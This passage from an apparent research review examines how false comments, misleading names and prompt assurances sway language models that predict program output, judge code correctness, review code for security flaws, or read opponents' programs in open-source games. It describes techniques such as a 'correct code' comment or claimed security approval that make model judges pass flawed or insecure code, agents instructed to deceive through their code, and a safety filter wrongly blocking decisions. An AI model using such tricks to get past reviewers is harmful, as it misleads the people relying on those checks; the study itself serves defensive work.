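The researchers also used the 800 CRUXEval programs for input prediction (finding an input that gives a stated result). With direct answering, false comments raised accuracy by an average of 4.2% in relative terms, and false print statements raised it by 1.1%. The comments raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.7%. With step-by-step prompting, the effects of comments and print statements were both below 1%.

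Models can make these gains without understanding the code better, because many inputs can lead to the same result and a model may find a correct one without following every branch. Suppose the question gives 0 as the result of `count_a` and asks for an input. A model that believes the comment "This branch never runs" will conclude that every text gives 0. It may answer `"hello"`, which is correct because it contains no "a". The false belief makes the program simpler to reason about, and many guesses are still correct. If the result were 3, the same belief would leave the model with no way to find an input.

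False hints did not have this side effect. They lowered accuracy on input prediction by 20.0% with direct answering and 11.6% with step-by-step prompting, while the structural changes lowered it by 26.6% and 19.7%. An experiment that tested only input prediction with generic false comments would have suggested that the comments did no harm, or even helped, although accuracy on output prediction for the same programs clearly fell.

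### False, missing and incomplete documentation

CodeCrash measures how much worse models do with false comments than with no comments, while Nikiema and colleagues found that true comments helped little when models could read the code. The two experiments used different tasks, but together they suggest that deleting a doubtful comment is safer than leaving it, at least when the code is short and complete.

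Documentation matters much more when a model cannot see the code. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) studied how complete a docstring must be for a language model to predict a function's output. They gave the model only the function's signature (its name and parameters), its docstring and an input.

Eghbali and colleagues' example of a poor docstring is incomplete rather than false. In a library that converts web pages to text, a function called `soft_br` has the docstring "Soft breaks". This is consistent with the code but omits that the function changes two stored settings, which other functions use later to format line breaks. Eghbali and colleagues therefore distinguish documentation that is consistent with the code from documentation that is equivalent to it. They call a docstring equivalent if a given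 language model can regenerate the function's code from the docstring and the rest of the file.

They built a tool, Documentary, to write such docstrings. It works in a loop:

- A model writes the body of the function from the current docstring and the surrounding file, without seeing the original body.
- The same model compares the new body with the original one and decides whether they behave alike.
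- If they differ, the model describes the differences and uses them to write a fuller docstring, and the loop starts again.

After five failed rounds, the tool makes one last attempt, in which the model deletes any docstring claim that matches nothing in the code. Judged by tests, Documentary produced equivalent docstrings for 53.4% of the functions, which came from real Python projects. The definition refers to a particular model, so a docstring that is sufficient for one model might not be for another.

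The equivalent docstrings made output prediction 12.8% to 24.5% more accurate than docstrings written by people or by a simpler automatic method did. So models can get much information about code's behaviour from a description alone, and ordinary descriptions omit much of that information.

In this task, the model is right to rely on the docstring, even a false one, because it has no code to check the docstring against.

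## Experiments on judging whether code is correct or secure

Developers and researchers also use language models to judge whether a program is correct, better than another solution, or insecure. Experiments have given conflicting results on how names and comments affect these judgments. In one, false comments made GPT-4o reject many correct programs that it would otherwise have accepted. In another, comments that falsely described insecure code as secure had almost no effect on eight models.

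A judge can accept an incorrect program or reject a correct one, and a comment can make either mistake more likely. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 correct programs and 40 of 100 incorrect ones. With a comment added to every program, it accepts 60 and 20. The comment has made the judge less likely to accept both kinds of program, but it still gives 140 right verdicts out of 200, so its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones has not changed. An experiment needs both kinds of program to separate these effects.

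### Verdicts on correctness

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges on beginner-level contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They took 200 problems for each language, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed all the comments. The judge saw the task and one solution, reasoned step by step and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers then made six changes, none of which affects the answer a program gives:

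- A comment at the top stating "correct code".
- A comment crediting the program to an expert.
- A comment crediting it to a beginner.
- Two or three comments that wrongly describe what the code does, using terms from the task. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote these.
- Random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names.
- An extra function that the program never calls.

One of their examples is a program meant to count the prime numbers up to 300. It tests each number for divisors starting from 1, and since 1 divides everything, it never counts a prime and prints 0. The judge rejected the program at first, but accepted it after the researchers added a comment crediting a code expert.

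The table shows how often two of the judges gave the right verdict on the Java programs.

| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 63.3% | 61.7% | 84.8% |
| "Correct code" | 91.8% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 65.5% |
| Expert author | 87.0% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 84.5% |
| Beginner author | 80.1% | 67.3% | 52.2% | 88.5% |
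| False description | 59.8% | 78.5% | 43.2% | 86.3% |
| Random variable names | 84.8% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Unused function | 81.5% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 78.5% |

False comments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 points, its largest loss. Averaged over the five languages, they lowered its accuracy by about 24 points on correct programs but raised it by about 17 points on incorrect ones. The comments mainly made the model more likely to judge programs incorrect, whether or not they were, so its overall accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

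We would expect a judge that believed the comments to be this harsh, because a program that does something other than its task is incorrect. In a case that Moon and colleagues examined, the judge used the false description to justify rejecting a correct program. GPT-4o could have checked the comments against the code, but it accepted more than a third of the incorrect Java programs even without comments, so its reading of the code was often unreliable.

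The comment "correct code" made every judge more lenient, and crediting a beginner made judges harsher in 95% of cases. Crediting an expert had smaller and less regular effects. The comment is the most worrying of these changes for anyone who relies on a judge, because someone submitting a bad program can easily add it. It raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 8B accepted from 12% to 46%, and lowered the share of incorrect ones it rejected from 95% to 72%.

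Random variable names made judges slightly more lenient in 80% of cases. In a further test on Python with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, one-letter names made it harsher, while longer names made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. The experiment did not test misleading names.

Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. It accepted 89% of the correct Python programs, up from 80%, and rejected 47% of the incorrect ones, down from 64%. Added length may therefore explain part of the comments' effect, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot explain the whole effect, because comments of similar length shifted the verdicts in opposite directions.

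#### Larger judges

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, and are sometimes less robust. False descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points in either direction, compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The average shift was 19.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for the 8B version.

The smaller models' scores had less room to change, though. GPT-4o-mini already rejected 93% of incorrect Python programs, so becoming harsher could hardly raise that figure. Its acceptance rate for correct Python programs had room to fall, and it dropped 25 points, about as much as GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 8B initially accepted only 12% of correct Python programs, so it could lose at most 12 points. These results support the claim that larger size did not protect the judges, but they are poor evidence that it made them worse.

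### Choosing between two solutions

A judge can also compare two programs and pick the better one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of responses, one that passes its tests and one that fails. The responses are solutions to programming problems, repairs to faulty programs, or proposed test cases. The researchers asked 26 models to pick the better response in each pair, and showed each pair in both orders. Random guessing would score 50%.

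Reasoning models did much better than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82% and Claude 4 Sonnet 80%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59%. Some models' accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on whether the right answer came first or second.

The conference version, *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds tests that alter the code. Its abstract reports that all the models were unstable and sensitive to variable naming, misleading comments and the order of the programs, but does not give the size or direction of these effects. The result agrees with Moon and colleagues' finding that judges respond to words that should not matter, and extends it to reasoning models. It is less clear how much of the instability comes from the meaning of the words, because a judge that changes its answer when two programs are swapped is probably unsure, and almost any small change could change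 its answer.

True comments may help a judge slightly. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues removed the comments from the candidate solutions, and the average accuracy of 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, though some judges did better without them.

### Comments that vouch for insecure code

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of security review, *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton wrote 100 programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, most of them 15 to 60 lines long. Each contained one known security vulnerability. Thornton prepared up to eight versions of each program, one without comments and up to seven with different kinds of comment, and kept the executable code the same in all of them.

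Three of the seven kinds of comment were ordinary: accurate comments that warned of the flaw, neutral comments that did not mention security, and misleading comments that described the code as safer than it was. Thornton calls the fourth kind adversarial. These comments claimed, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. The other three kinds were more elaborate false assurances, which Thornton added to only 30 of the programs.

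The reviewers were five commercial models and three with publicly available weights. Thornton asked each model to list the vulnerabilities it found, and counted a flaw as detected if the response contained one of the keywords chosen for that flaw.

#### The paired comparison

Thornton gave every reviewer the same programs with and without the adversarial comments, then could count the programs on which the result changed. If the comments have no effect, the changes are due to chance, and a reviewer should lose about as many detections as it gains.

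| Reviewer | Detected, no comments | Detected, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
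| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Across all eight reviewers, the comments coincided with 48 newly missed flaws and 53 newly detected ones. Thornton used McNemar's test to calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each change were a coin toss. DeepSeek Chat had the most uneven split, with one loss and five gains, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for each model's change included zero, so each model's results were compatible with no effect.

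The interval for Llama 3.3 70B includes zero but is wide. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from about 8 points better to 10 points worse. Thornton argues that the experiment would almost certainly have detected a 10-point loss, but the calculation behind this claim assumes that hardly any results would change in the other direction. That assumption is reasonable for Claude Opus 4.6 but wrong for the three open models, whose results often changed both ways, so a moderate loss remains possible for any one of them. It is much less likely that all eight models lost accuracy and the losses happened to cancel.

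Accurate comments had just as little effect on the reviewers. When comments correctly warned of the flaw, the five commercial models' detection rates ranged from 0.1 points lower to 3 points higher than with no comments. This supports the view that their findings depended on the code.

The more elaborate assurances seemed to improve detection by 2 to 11 points, but Thornton traced most of this to the choice of programs. The 30 programs that received these comments were easier, and none were in Java. Without comments, the commercial models detected 98.0% of the flaws in these programs, compared with 90.5% in the other 70. When detection was compared on the same programs, the effect was close to zero.

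#### What the scoring leaves out

All 100 programs were insecure, so a reviewer that reported every flaw it could think of, regardless of the code, would have scored well whatever the comments said. Thornton lists the failure to measure false alarms as a limitation. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) argues more generally that the effect of such a cue depends on how it changes judgments of both vulnerable and safe code.

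The keyword scoring raises a smaller doubt, because a reviewer that repeated a comment's assurance that there was no SQL injection might be credited with finding the flaw. Thornton checked 74 responses and found one such case among the 14 with elaborate assurances. The paper gives no separate rate for the adversarial comments in the main comparison.

### Telling the reviewer that the code is safe

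Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) did include safe code in *When AI Agrees Too Much*. For the controlled part of their study, they sampled 250 pairs of files from real projects. Each pair was a file with a publicly recorded vulnerability and the same file after its repair. Three of the vulnerable files were empty placeholders, which left 497 files. These were much longer than Thornton's programs, with a median of 707 lines, and the median repair changed only five lines.

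In this experiment, the false text was in the prompt and the files were unchanged. One prompt was neutral. Two suggested that the code was vulnerable, one mildly and one by naming the type of vulnerability. Two suggested that it was secure, one mildly and one by stating that a particular type of vulnerability was absent. The table compares the neutral prompt with the last of these.

| Reviewer | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral to assured | Repaired files flagged, neutral to assured |
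|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% to 3.6% | 96.8% to 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% to 8.5% | 68.4% to 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% to 53.8% | 95.2% to 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% to 75.5% | 95.7% to 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% to 79.4% | 92.8% to 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% to 88.8% | 88.0% to 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 240 of the 247 vulnerable files under the neutral prompt to flagging 9. This drop is little evidence that it became worse at finding flaws, because under the neutral prompt it had also flagged nearly every repaired file, so its verdicts contained almost no information about which files were vulnerable. Some flags on repaired files may be correct, since those files may have other defects. But the researchers found that, for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, most of the reasons given for flagging vulnerable files concerned something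 other than the recorded vulnerability.

The assurance therefore mainly changed how readily the models raised an alarm. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between its flag rates for vulnerable and repaired files even widened, from about 2 points to 21, because the assurance removed more false alarms than true ones. But the model also missed a quarter of the vulnerable files, up from under 3% without the assurance, and a project that relied on the model would have received no warning about them.

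The effect of mild assurances varied much more between models. They lowered detection by 54 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 23 points for GPT-4o-mini, and less than 2 points for the other four models.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) also concludes that context in security review changes how readily a model flags code more than how well it tells vulnerable code from safe code. Shahriar and colleagues added details such as the author's identity, or an earlier analysis that had marked a function safe or vulnerable, and these cues influenced all eight models they tested.

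### Why the results conflict

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that code judges are sensitive to the model, task format and prompt wording. The experiments above differ in all three, so no single comparison isolates the cause.

Thornton probably did not find smaller effects than Moon and colleagues just because some of the models were newer. Moon and colleagues tested models from 2023 to early 2025, while Thornton included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which were current in February 2026, but Thornton's older open models resisted the comments just as well. Llama 3.3 70B lost 1 point to false assurances in Thornton's experiment, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B became 25 points worse at rejecting incorrect Python programs once they carried the comment "correct code", a difference that age cannot explain. Newer models did not always do better in the study by Alexopoulos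 and colleagues either, where the strong assurance reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's detections more than those of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

A difference in how persuasive the text was doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two results. Neither Moon and colleagues nor Thornton revised their comments in response to a model's verdicts, and Thornton's assurances were, if anything, more detailed than the two words "correct code". Whether text is fixed or adapted matters more for how far Thornton's result generalizes. In a later part of their study, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that text adapted to the reviewer succeeded far more often than fixed text. *Trusting the Tool* also contrasts Thornton's result with a study called ALIBI, in which comments with invented claims of safety did help vulnerable code evade detection.

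The prompt probably accounts for part of the conflict. Thornton asked for a list of vulnerabilities, which encourages a model to report something. The models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested flagged almost everything under a neutral prompt, so they might have dismissed a comment without checking it. When the same researchers put the assurance in the prompt, most models accepted it. As with false instructions from a user, trusting a prompt is easier to defend than trusting a comment. Instructions can also reduce the effect of comments. When Thornton told the commercial reviewers to treat comments as untrusted, the number of flaws they newly missed because of adversarial comments fell from 14 to 4.

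The tasks also require different kinds of judgment. To decide that a program does its task, a judge has to work out what the program computes for every input, and a false description supplies an answer without that work. A search for a security flaw can succeed by recognising a familiar pattern, such as a database query built by joining pieces of text. Thornton uses this difference to explain why his reviewers did better than the models tested by Lam and colleagues, which became much less accurate at predicting program output when the code contained false comments. The explanation fits the results, but Alexopoulos and colleagues also asked for security verdicts and found large effects, so a security task does not by itself protect a model from being misled.

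How visible the flaw is may matter more. Words influenced the judges most where they found the code hardest to assess. Thornton's programs were short, and ordinary analysis tools, which search code for known patterns, could detect every flaw in them. The files in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues were many times longer, and the models mostly failed to identify the recorded vulnerability even when they flagged the file. The incorrect contest programs had no standard pattern to recognise, and GPT-4o missed about 40% of them before anyone added a comment.

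Thornton's results for the three open models count against this account. These models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws when the code had no comments, so many of the flaws were hard for them to see. False assurances did not make them miss more. A single Java program with a complex, multi-step authorisation check gives slim evidence for the account. It was the only program on which adversarial comments misled several reviewers at once, and three of the commercial models missed its flaw. A better test would give the same models the same assurances on programs with obvious and subtle flaws, and on repaired versions of each, and ask for both kinds of verdict.

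## Experiments on reading strategy programs in open-source games

Reading an opponent's program in an open-source game is much like reviewing code from an untrusted author. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner provide the main evidence on how well language models read such programs. They built a benchmark called SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation) and had models write programs that played against each other.

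### The SPARC benchmark

SPARC consists of 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public Python library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long and average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers by running the programs.

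The Axelrod documentation calls a strategy "nice" if it never defects first. A nice strategy always gets a "yes" in SPARC because the opponent never defects, so the question is close to asking whether a strategy is nice. The answer is "yes" for tit-for-tat and "no" for a constant defector.

Each strategy appears in three versions:

- Original: the code as it appears in the library.
- Masked: the same code with generic class names and no comments or docstrings.
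- Scrambled: the masked code with random strings in place of the names of classes, functions, variables and parameters.

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers removed comments only from the masked and scrambled versions, though the main text could give the impression that all three versions lack them. This matters because the library's docstrings often reveal the answer. According to Axelrod's *Strategy index*, which lists these descriptions, a strategy called Appeaser starts by cooperating and switches its move whenever the opponent defects. Against a constant cooperator it never switches, so the answer is "yes". AverageCopier cooperates as often as its opponent has, after a random first move, while NiceAverageCopier does the same but always starts by cooperating. A model could tell the two apart from the docstrings, or even from the word "Nice", without tracing the code.

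### Whether scrambling had only a minor effect

The researchers tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, received only the direct question. The other ten also received a step-by-step prompt, which asked them to reason before answering "yes" or "no". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original, masked and scrambled versions, in that order. The averages are calculated from the rows for the ten models that received both prompts.

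| Model | Direct answering | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.2 / 47.3 / 41.5 | 79.7 / 80.1 / 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.4 / 58.1 / 43.6 | 75.1 / 75.1 / 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59.8 / 59.3 / 51.9 | 83.8 / 83.8 / 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 68.5 / 66.4 / 49.8 | 83.0 / 80.1 / 75.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 / 75.9 / 77.2 | 86.7 / 85.9 / 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 72.2 | 86.3 / 87.6 / 81.7 |
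| GPT-4o mini | 49.4 / 46.5 / 46.5 | 80.1 / 78.4 / 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2 / 63.5 / 60.6 | 82.2 / 78.8 / 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.6 / 73.0 / 77.6 | 83.4 / 87.1 / 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 / 78.8 / 78.0 | 85.1 / 85.1 / 83.8 |
| Average of these ten | 64.7 / 64.6 / 59.9 | 82.5 / 82.2 / 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 / 84.2 / 83.4 | not tested |
| o4-mini | 87.6 / 88.0 / 84.2 | not tested |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that scrambling had only a minor impact on accuracy, which is fair for the strongest models. The best model, o4-mini, lost 3.4 points, or about eight programs, and DeepSeek-R1 gained slightly. GPT-4.1 lost 1.3 points with step-by-step prompting.

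That description does not fit the other models well. Qwen 2.5 Coder lost almost 19 points with direct answering, and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 with step-by-step prompting. With step-by-step prompting, all ten models did worse on the scrambled code than on the original, by an average of 6.3 points. Their average error rate rose by about a third, from 17.5% to 23.7%. This effect is still small compared with that of the prompt, since step-by-step prompting raised average accuracy on the original code by almost 18 points.

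Nearly all of the loss came between the masked and scrambled versions. Removing the strategy's name, comments and docstrings made almost no difference on average, although the docstrings often contained the answer. This agrees with Nikiema and colleagues' finding that true comments add little when a model can read the code. The names inside the program seem to have mattered more, perhaps because a reader can tell from a name like `history` which record the code uses.

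The scores don't show whether the models needed the meaning of those names or just found random strings hard to tell apart, like the look-alike names used by Le, Pham and colleagues. A version with short neutral names, such as `var1`, would have separated the two explanations. The prompt for scrambled code also included a note that the names were random and that the model should rely on the logic. An opponent using misleading names would not include such a note.

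#### The missing share of cooperative strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how many of the 239 strategies always cooperate, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If 60% did, a model could score 60% by answering "yes" every time, without reading anything. Mistral Small's 40.2% with direct answering would then be close to the 40% that a model would get by always answering "no". If only 40% of the strategies always cooperated, the same score would suggest a model that almost always answered "yes".

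Always giving the more common of the two answers scores at least 50%. With direct answering, Qwen 2.5 Coder's 49.8% on scrambled code was therefore no better than this baseline, and four other models scored below 52%. Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini scored below 50% even on the original code, so they had little accuracy to lose. Their small changes after scrambling do not show that they ignored names, and including these two models lowers the average loss with direct answering.

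The paper also reports only overall accuracy, without separating strategies wrongly judged cooperative from those wrongly judged uncooperative. The two mistakes affect a player differently, so a model could keep the same score while becoming much easier to exploit.

The labels for random strategies may be partly luck, because the researchers describe running each strategy for ten rounds and do not mention repeated runs. For example, a strategy with a 90% chance of cooperating in each round has a 35% chance of cooperating in all ten. A reader who understood this strategy perfectly would answer "no" and still be wrong about a third of the time. The models were significantly less accurate on random strategies than on the others, perhaps partly because of these unstable labels.

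### Memorised strategies

Models may also know some of these strategies already. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments that made the iterated game famous, and the library's code and descriptions are public. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that text about strategies in the models' training data may have influenced the programs they wrote in the games. The same concern applies to SPARC, where a model might recognise a program and recall what it does.

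Masking does little to stop a model from recalling a program it has seen before, because the functions, variables and overall text remain familiar. Scrambling does more to prevent recall, but leaves the numbers and the program's structure in place. Scrambling may therefore reduce accuracy partly by making programs harder to recall, though Le, Pham and colleagues found that recall explained little of the loss in their renaming experiment.

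One way to check whether a model's mistakes come from badly remembered positions is to disguise a familiar game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a version of tic-tac-toe in which each square carries a number from 1 to 9, arranged so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The game looks different, but the possible moves and outcomes are the same. If the mistakes do come from badly remembered positions, the model's play should get worse once it no longer recognises the game.

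A more direct check for SPARC would use edits that change the correct answer. Someone could add a defection in the fifth round to a strategy that always cooperates, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often a model still answered "yes". Changing the opponent would also work, since a model cannot have memorised a result for every possible opponent.

### False names in strategy programs

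SPARC removes names but never makes them false, and none of the open-source-game experiments includes a defector disguised by the name `tit_for_tat`. The closest evidence comes from ordinary code. Le and colleagues warn that malware authors could choose harmless-looking names so that a model confidently concludes the code is safe, and a defector with a cooperative name would use the same trick.

A model that does almost as well on masked code can still be misled by false names. In Face/Off's directional test, GPT-4o-mini did no worse with neutral names, but borrowed names still misled it.

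SPARC would be easy to adapt to test whether false names and docstrings push models toward the answers they imply. Researchers could give each strategy the class name and docstring of another strategy whose correct answer is the opposite. The neutral-name version would show how often a model answers wrongly without a false name, and any errors beyond that rate would be in the direction the false name implies. Random strategies would have to be left out because their correct answers are unstable.

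### What a misreading costs

In a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is possible to calculate exactly how many points a player loses by believing a false name. Suppose the opponent's program is either a true reciprocator, which cooperates only if the player will cooperate, or a disguised defector. The reciprocator cannot be tit-for-tat, which would have no earlier moves to copy, so it has to base its move on the player's program.

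Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a formal proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Because the proof is about what the opponent's code does, misleading names cannot affect the result.

Let *p* be the probability that the opponent is a reciprocator.

| Player's choice | Against a reciprocator | Against a disguised defector | Expected payoff |
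|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3*p* |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating scores 3*p* points on average, where *p* is the probability that the program is a reciprocator, and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds one third. Trusting a disguised defector loses the player 1 point (0 instead of 1), while defecting against a true reciprocator loses 2 (1 instead of 3). A player who can't tell which kind of program it faces should therefore cooperate unless defectors are more than twice as common as reciprocators.

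In the earlier illustration with Bayes' rule, a reader who noticed a conflict between name and logic estimated a 91%, 50% or 9% chance that the name was true, depending on the source. With these payoffs, the player should cooperate in the first two cases and defect in the third. If disguises became common enough to push *p* below one third, careful players would also defect against true reciprocators.

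The rule depends on there being only two kinds of program. If some opponents cooperate unconditionally, a player who defects against them gets 5 points. Suppose 40% of programs are reciprocators, 40% always cooperate and 20% are disguised defectors. Cooperating scores 2.4 points on average and defecting scores 2.6, so defecting scores higher even though reciprocators make up more than a third of programs. SPARC gives reciprocators and unconditional cooperators the same label, so a model could answer every question correctly and still fail to identify which opponents would punish a defection.

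Repeating the game greatly reduces the loss from trusting a false name. Over ten rounds, a player who cooperates first and then copies the opponent would get 30 points against a true tit-for-tat and 9 against a constant defector. A player who always defects would get 14 and 10. Copying therefore scores only 1 point less if the name is false, and it has a higher expected score whenever the chance of a true tit-for-tat is above 1 in 17, or about 6%.

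### Agents told to deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether deception helps models that write the programs themselves. They used one model, Kimi K2, and told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They used the same design for the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of their colour.

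The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three types did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the others. The researchers then simulated a population in which the types that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over and the deceptive agents died out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one could both be stable.

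GPT-4o classified the programs, and "feints", programs designed mainly to mislead, were rare except in the deceptive agents' output. But GPT-4o could also read each agent's written plan, which the opponent never saw. It might therefore have counted a program as a feint because the plan was misleading, even if the code was not, as with the decoy function that was planned for the Coin Game program but is missing from the published code.

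In that example, names carried over from the plan to the finished program better than comments did. The plan called for reusing the opponent's own helper functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar", and for hiding the program's look-ahead behind generic names. The finished program contains `wrap_dist` and `get_wrap_move`, as planned, as well as `score_after`, which calculates the result of a possible move. These names are accurate, so they disguise the code without making false claims about it. The experiment cannot show how much they helped.

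The agents' opponents could also see the previous program and the full history of play before each match, so one match would have exposed a disguised defector. Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied on past moves. False names would be more likely to deceive in a single match between agents that had not played each other before, but the researchers did not test this.

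*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar result for bidding agents, which lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive but did not win more. The density of deception in GPT-5's single-turn bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, while win rates stayed below 0.12. The paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*, refers to agents that adapt over repeated play, which these did not.

#### Programs that search the opponent's text

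In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar opponents. The programs could not consult a language model during play, so the prompt suggested simple checks on the opponent's text, such as counting the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" or looking at its length. Across ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds of mutual cooperation, the programs cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

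Both players had the same instructions, so neither was trying to exploit the other. An opponent could easily fool a program that counts words by storing "COOPERATE" in an unused variable. This would mislead a program instead of a language model.

### Strategies written in plain language

In a follow-up, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), models judge the opponent directly, and each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. Glass notes that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. A modern program could ask a language model to analyse its opponent, and Glass argues that the program is then almost unnecessary.

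One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass values money logarithmically, so each extra unit is worth less than the last, and receiving a share adds about five times as much value as giving one removes. A strategy that others misread as selfish therefore loses far more than it could gain by withholding one share.

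Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, then repeated the 81 decisions with two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78, although Claude Fable 5's safety filter wrongly blocked eight decisions, which an older model made instead. The disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as subsidising defectors. These are the only results here from leading models of 2026, and they show that such models read honest descriptions consistently. Agreement does not prove the judges right, since they could share a mistake.

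The tournament did not include false descriptions, but Glass defines the relevant failure. A strategy is "intensional" if it reacts to features of the opponent's text that have no effect on behaviour, such as self-labels, style or keywords. The definition would cover a strategy that shared with any document calling itself generous, or a player that relied on the name `tit_for_tat`.

One result shows that judging a strategy by appearance can be risky even when the texts are honest. A strategy called Anti-exploiter shares with recipients that appear cooperative or kind. It shared with Cooperation coalition, which is cooperative but punishes defectors and strategies that it classes as too generous to them. Cooperation coalition classed Anti-exploiter as too generous and took everything in return. Anti-exploiter finished with 55.6 points and Cooperation coalition with 59.0. Mirror came first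 with 59.1. It shares only with recipients that would share with it, and a friendly description does not establish whether they would.

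## What model transcripts and internal measurements show

A false name can mislead a model in more than one way. For example, a model might describe a function called `compute_max` as finding the largest input when the function adds its inputs.

- The model may be unable to trace the addition, so it guesses from the name.
- It may trace the addition correctly but give the name more weight when it answers.
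- It may know that the function adds and repeat the word "max" anyway, because it treats the name as something to pass on.

Accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Shen and colleagues note that their Face/Off results are consistent with models learning strong word associations during training, but do not directly identify a mechanism.

A model's confidence is also inconclusive evidence of how misleading names affect it. Le and colleagues tested whether misleading names make small models confidently wrong, as they can with people. They split the answers into two groups by how far the false names were from the original meaning, then compared the groups at each level of confidence. The gap between the groups showed no consistent pattern across those levels.

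The text that a model writes around its answer gives better evidence, as do measurements of what it computes along the way.

### False names in scrambled JavaScript

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, on code that had been run through an obfuscator, a tool designed to make code hard to read. An obfuscator rearranges a program's instructions and moves its strings and many of its names into an encoded table. To restore readable code, a model has to decode the table and put the names back.

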